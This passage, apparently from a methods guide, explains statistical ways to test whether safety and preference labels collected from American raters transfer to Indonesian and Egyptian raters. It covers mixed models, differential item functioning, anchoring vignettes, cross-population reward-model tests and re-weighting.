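yᵢⱼ = β₀ + γgᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼ₉ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is rater i's rating of output j, and gᵢ is 0 for Americans and 1 for Indonesians. The term uᵢ is the rater's strictness, vⱼ is the output's severity, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining noise.

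The population term, γ, measures the threshold shift. If γ is 0.4, Indonesians rate the average output 0.4 points higher. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of raters, because a few unusually strict people can make a country look strict. If individual strictness varied as much as it did in D3, the standard error would be about 0.20 points with 20 raters per country and 0.06 with 200, however many outputs each person rated.

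The population-by-item term, w_jg, measures re-ordering, which is how much more or less severe population g considers a particular output than its general strictness would predict.

The variance of w shows how often preference labels should carry over. If severity varies by σᵥ² and these particular reactions by σ_w², the correlation between the two populations' views of severity is

ρ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σ_w²)

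If both follow a bell curve, the populations put this share of pairs in the same order:

0.5 + arcsin(ρ) / π

With variances of 1 and 0.25, ρ is 0.8 and the share is about 80%. The company can compare this prediction with the preference labels it collected from the same raters.

In the example, Indonesians are stricter only about religion and sexuality, so a single γ for all outputs would be misleading, and γ should be allowed to differ by topic. Preference labels should then carry over when both outputs concern religion or sexuality, and fail more often when only one does. If pairs where both do also fall well below their ceiling, the populations also disagree about how to rank outputs within the topic.

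#### Differential item functioning

The populations may disagree about some outputs for reasons that no topic label captures. Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, can identify these outputs individually. Test designers used it to check whether a question was harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. In labelling, it can check whether equally strict raters from two countries give an output different labels.

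Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, review the usual approach, which fits this logistic regression to each item:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

For safety labels, p is the probability that a rater calls the output unsafe, θ is the rater's strictness, measured by how many outputs they call unsafe in total, and g is the rater's population. If β₂ is positive and β₃ is zero, Indonesians are more likely to call this output unsafe than Americans who are equally strict overall. Researchers call this uniform differential functioning.

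If β₃ is not zero, the gap between the populations depends on how strict the raters are. Suppose strict Americans usually call a joke unsafe and lenient Americans don't, but strict and lenient Indonesians call it unsafe equally often. The joke's labels then seem to reflect harm for Americans but something else for Indonesians, which points to a construct difference. The result would be the same if the Indonesians didn't understand the joke and guessed, so the company should ask them to explain their labels.

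The method needs many raters to label a small set of outputs. Scott and colleagues recommend at least 200 people per group. The company could have 200 Americans and 200 Indonesians label the same 50 outputs, which would again take 20,000 labels.

Because the method matches raters on their total score, it can't detect a uniform threshold shift. It can also create false differences. If Indonesians are stricter about a fifth of the outputs by 1 unit on the log-odds scale, those outputs will appear to differ by about 0.8 and all the others by about −0.2, since the estimated differences have to sum to roughly zero. Scott and colleagues call these false effects pseudo-DIF. One remedy, called purification, is to recalculate the total without the outputs that show the largest differences.

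With 50 outputs and two tests each, about five results would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The company should correct for this and ignore differences too small to matter. Several studies in the review used a cut-off of 0.64 on the log-odds scale. A difference of that size would raise a 30% chance of an "unsafe" label to about 45%. Scott and colleagues warn that published cut-offs differ widely, so the company should choose one before it sees the results.

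Even a large and reliable difference doesn't show what caused it. If Indonesians read the outputs in translation, the translation may have changed the meaning. Response styles can also distort rating-scale results. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* addresses this problem by modifying the regression.

#### Anchoring vignettes

People can agree about an output and still use the rating scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, give an example from surveys of health. They quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, which had both the highest life expectancy of any Indian state and the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with very poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest rates of self-reported illness.

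King and colleagues' solution was to have people rate themselves and several fictional characters, described in short anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. In one set of vignettes, every character lacks clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who will probably win and has promised to fix the problem, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. People rate how much influence each character has on the government, and researchers use these ratings to adjust people's ratings of their own influence.

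For safety labels, the vignettes would be reference outputs that range from mild to severe. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes a simple adjustment that uses three vignettes to convert a five-point rating to a seven-point scale. A rating below that of the mildest vignette becomes 1, a rating equal to it becomes 2, one between those of the first and second vignettes becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a rating above that of the most severe.

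Suppose an American rates the three reference outputs 2, 3 and 5, and rates a new output 4. An Indonesian rates the references 1, 2 and 4, and rates the new output 3. Both place the new output between the second and third references, so both ratings become 5. The raw scores differed only because the two people used the scale differently.

One of the adjustment's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate. This is probably easier to satisfy with safety labels than with surveys, because safety raters always judge outputs, not themselves, both in the vignettes and in the other items.

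Adjusting ratings with vignettes assumes vignette equivalence, which means that everyone sees the same level of the trait in each vignette, apart from random error. This assumption is a serious problem for harm labels, because the company wants to find out whether two populations see the same harm in an output. If Indonesians consider a reference joke about religion more harmful than Americans do, the adjustment will treat their real disagreement as a difference in scale use and remove it.

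The assumptions can fail even for more concrete subjects. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them using answers from people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries to questions about mobility and cognition. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries.

The company should therefore choose reference outputs on topics where the populations seem to agree, such as violence and crime in the example. It should also check how often raters in each country put the references in the wrong order or give two of them the same rating. If this happens much more often in one country, the references probably don't mean the same thing there. Vignettes can correct for differences in how the populations use the rating scale once the company has good reason to believe that both mean the same thing by "harm", but they can't establish that.

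### Testing a trained model

To measure how much of a difference in labels remains after training, the company needs to train a reward model on each population's preference labels and test every model on every population's labels. Comparing the labels directly doesn't show this. The table shows what the results might look like with Egypt as a third population. Each figure, also invented, is the percentage of pairs on which the model picks the response that the test population's panel preferred.

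| Model | Tested on Americans | Tested on Indonesians | Tested on Egyptians |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no further tuning | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Tuned on Americans | 70% | 66% | 61% |
| Tuned on Indonesians | 67% | 68% | 62% |
| Tuned on Egyptians | 65% | 63% | 67% |
| Second panel from the test population | 76% | 74% | 73% |

Tuning on Indonesian labels improves accuracy for Indonesians by 8 points over the general model, but tuning on American labels improves it by 6, so only 2 of the 8 points depend on having Indonesian labels. For Egyptians, Egyptian labels add 8 points and American labels add only 2. Oh and colleagues' test did not include a model tuned on another country's labels, and without that comparison it is easy to credit all 8 points to local values.

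The last row is the noise ceiling. Guessing would score 50%, so the company should subtract that before dividing:

share of the ceiling reached = (accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

For Indonesians, the American-tuned model reaches 67% of the ceiling and the Indonesian-tuned one reaches 75%. For Egyptians, the American-tuned model reaches 48% and the Egyptian-tuned one reaches 74%. American labels carry over to Indonesians nearly as well as Indonesians' own, but much less well to Egyptians. Dividing the raw percentages would hide much of this shortfall, since the American-tuned model's result for Egyptians would be 61/73, or 84%, instead of 48%.

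The comparison is fair only if all the models learn from the same pairs, with the same number of labels and the same method of combining them. The test should use pairs and raters left out of training. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The test set also has to be large. If two models disagree on 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly √(0.2/n), where n is the number of pairs. That is about 2.6 points with 300 pairs and 1 point with 2,000. A test with 300 pairs could not distinguish the 2-point advantage of Indonesian labels from chance.

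Checking items on which the target population's raters were unanimous separately also helps, because the labels on those items are less noisy. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which matched American labels more often than Singaporean ones overall. On unanimous posts, it still matched 95.3% of American labels but only 87.1% of Singaporean ones, so greater disagreement among Singaporean raters probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

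### What to do when labels fail

#### Re-weighting the raters

If the source pool has the wrong mix of people, the company can give more weight to the groups it lacks. Each rater's weight is

group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

Suppose 80% of the American raters are under 40, while only half of the target population is. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and older ones get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 30% of the younger raters and 60% of the older ones call an output unsafe, reweighting raises the overall share from 36% to 45%.

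Re-weighting makes the result noisier because it relies heavily on a few people. The effective number of raters is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For 100 raters with these weights, it is 10,000/156.25, or 64.

The re-weighted share lies between the lowest and highest shares among the groups. If 75% of Indonesians call the output unsafe, no weighting of these two groups can produce that share. Re-weighting also fails if the pool contains nobody from an important group, or if the raters don't recognise a local insult.

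Most importantly, re-weighting assumes that people in the same demographic group judge content similarly in both countries, which was not true of age and gender groups in D3. The company should check the re-weighted labels against a sample of labels from Indonesian annotators before using them.

#### Collecting labels only where they are needed

In the Indonesian example, American labels do almost as well as Indonesian ones on four-fifths of the outputs. The company can keep the American labels for those outputs and collect Indonesian labels for the ones about religion and sexuality. If it has 50,000 outputs with the same mix of topics, collecting five new labels for each output about religion and sexuality would cost about $80,000, compared with $400,000 for relabelling everything. It should also collect Indonesian labels for a random sample of outputs on the other topics, in case the test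 missed a problem.

The company may need to replace even fewer preference labels. If the test shows that labels carry over for pairs in which both outputs concern religion or sexuality, the company can keep those labels and would first replace the ones for pairs in which only one output does.

#### Keeping separate models

When two populations rank many outputs differently, pooling their labels produces a compromise that may suit neither. Separate reward models avoid this, but each needs enough local labels. A model with shared inner layers and a separate output layer for each country needs fewer local labels, and this design performed better than separate classifiers in CREHate.

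A separate model for Indonesia would still combine labels from people who disagree, and it could adopt a majority's hostility towards a minority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell disagreements worth preserving from undesirable ones, such as those caused by poor training. A test of transfer only measures whether the labels predict local judgements, so the company has to decide which of those judgements its chatbot should follow.

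#### Reporting the limit

A company that can't afford new labels can at least publish what it found. In the example, it would say that its labels came from Americans and that, in a test on Indonesian raters, the labels came within 1 point of the ceiling on most topics but fell more than 21 points short on religion and sexuality. It should also give the test date and name the populations it hasn't tested, so that a developer in Egypt doesn't mistake the Indonesian result for evidence about Egyptians.
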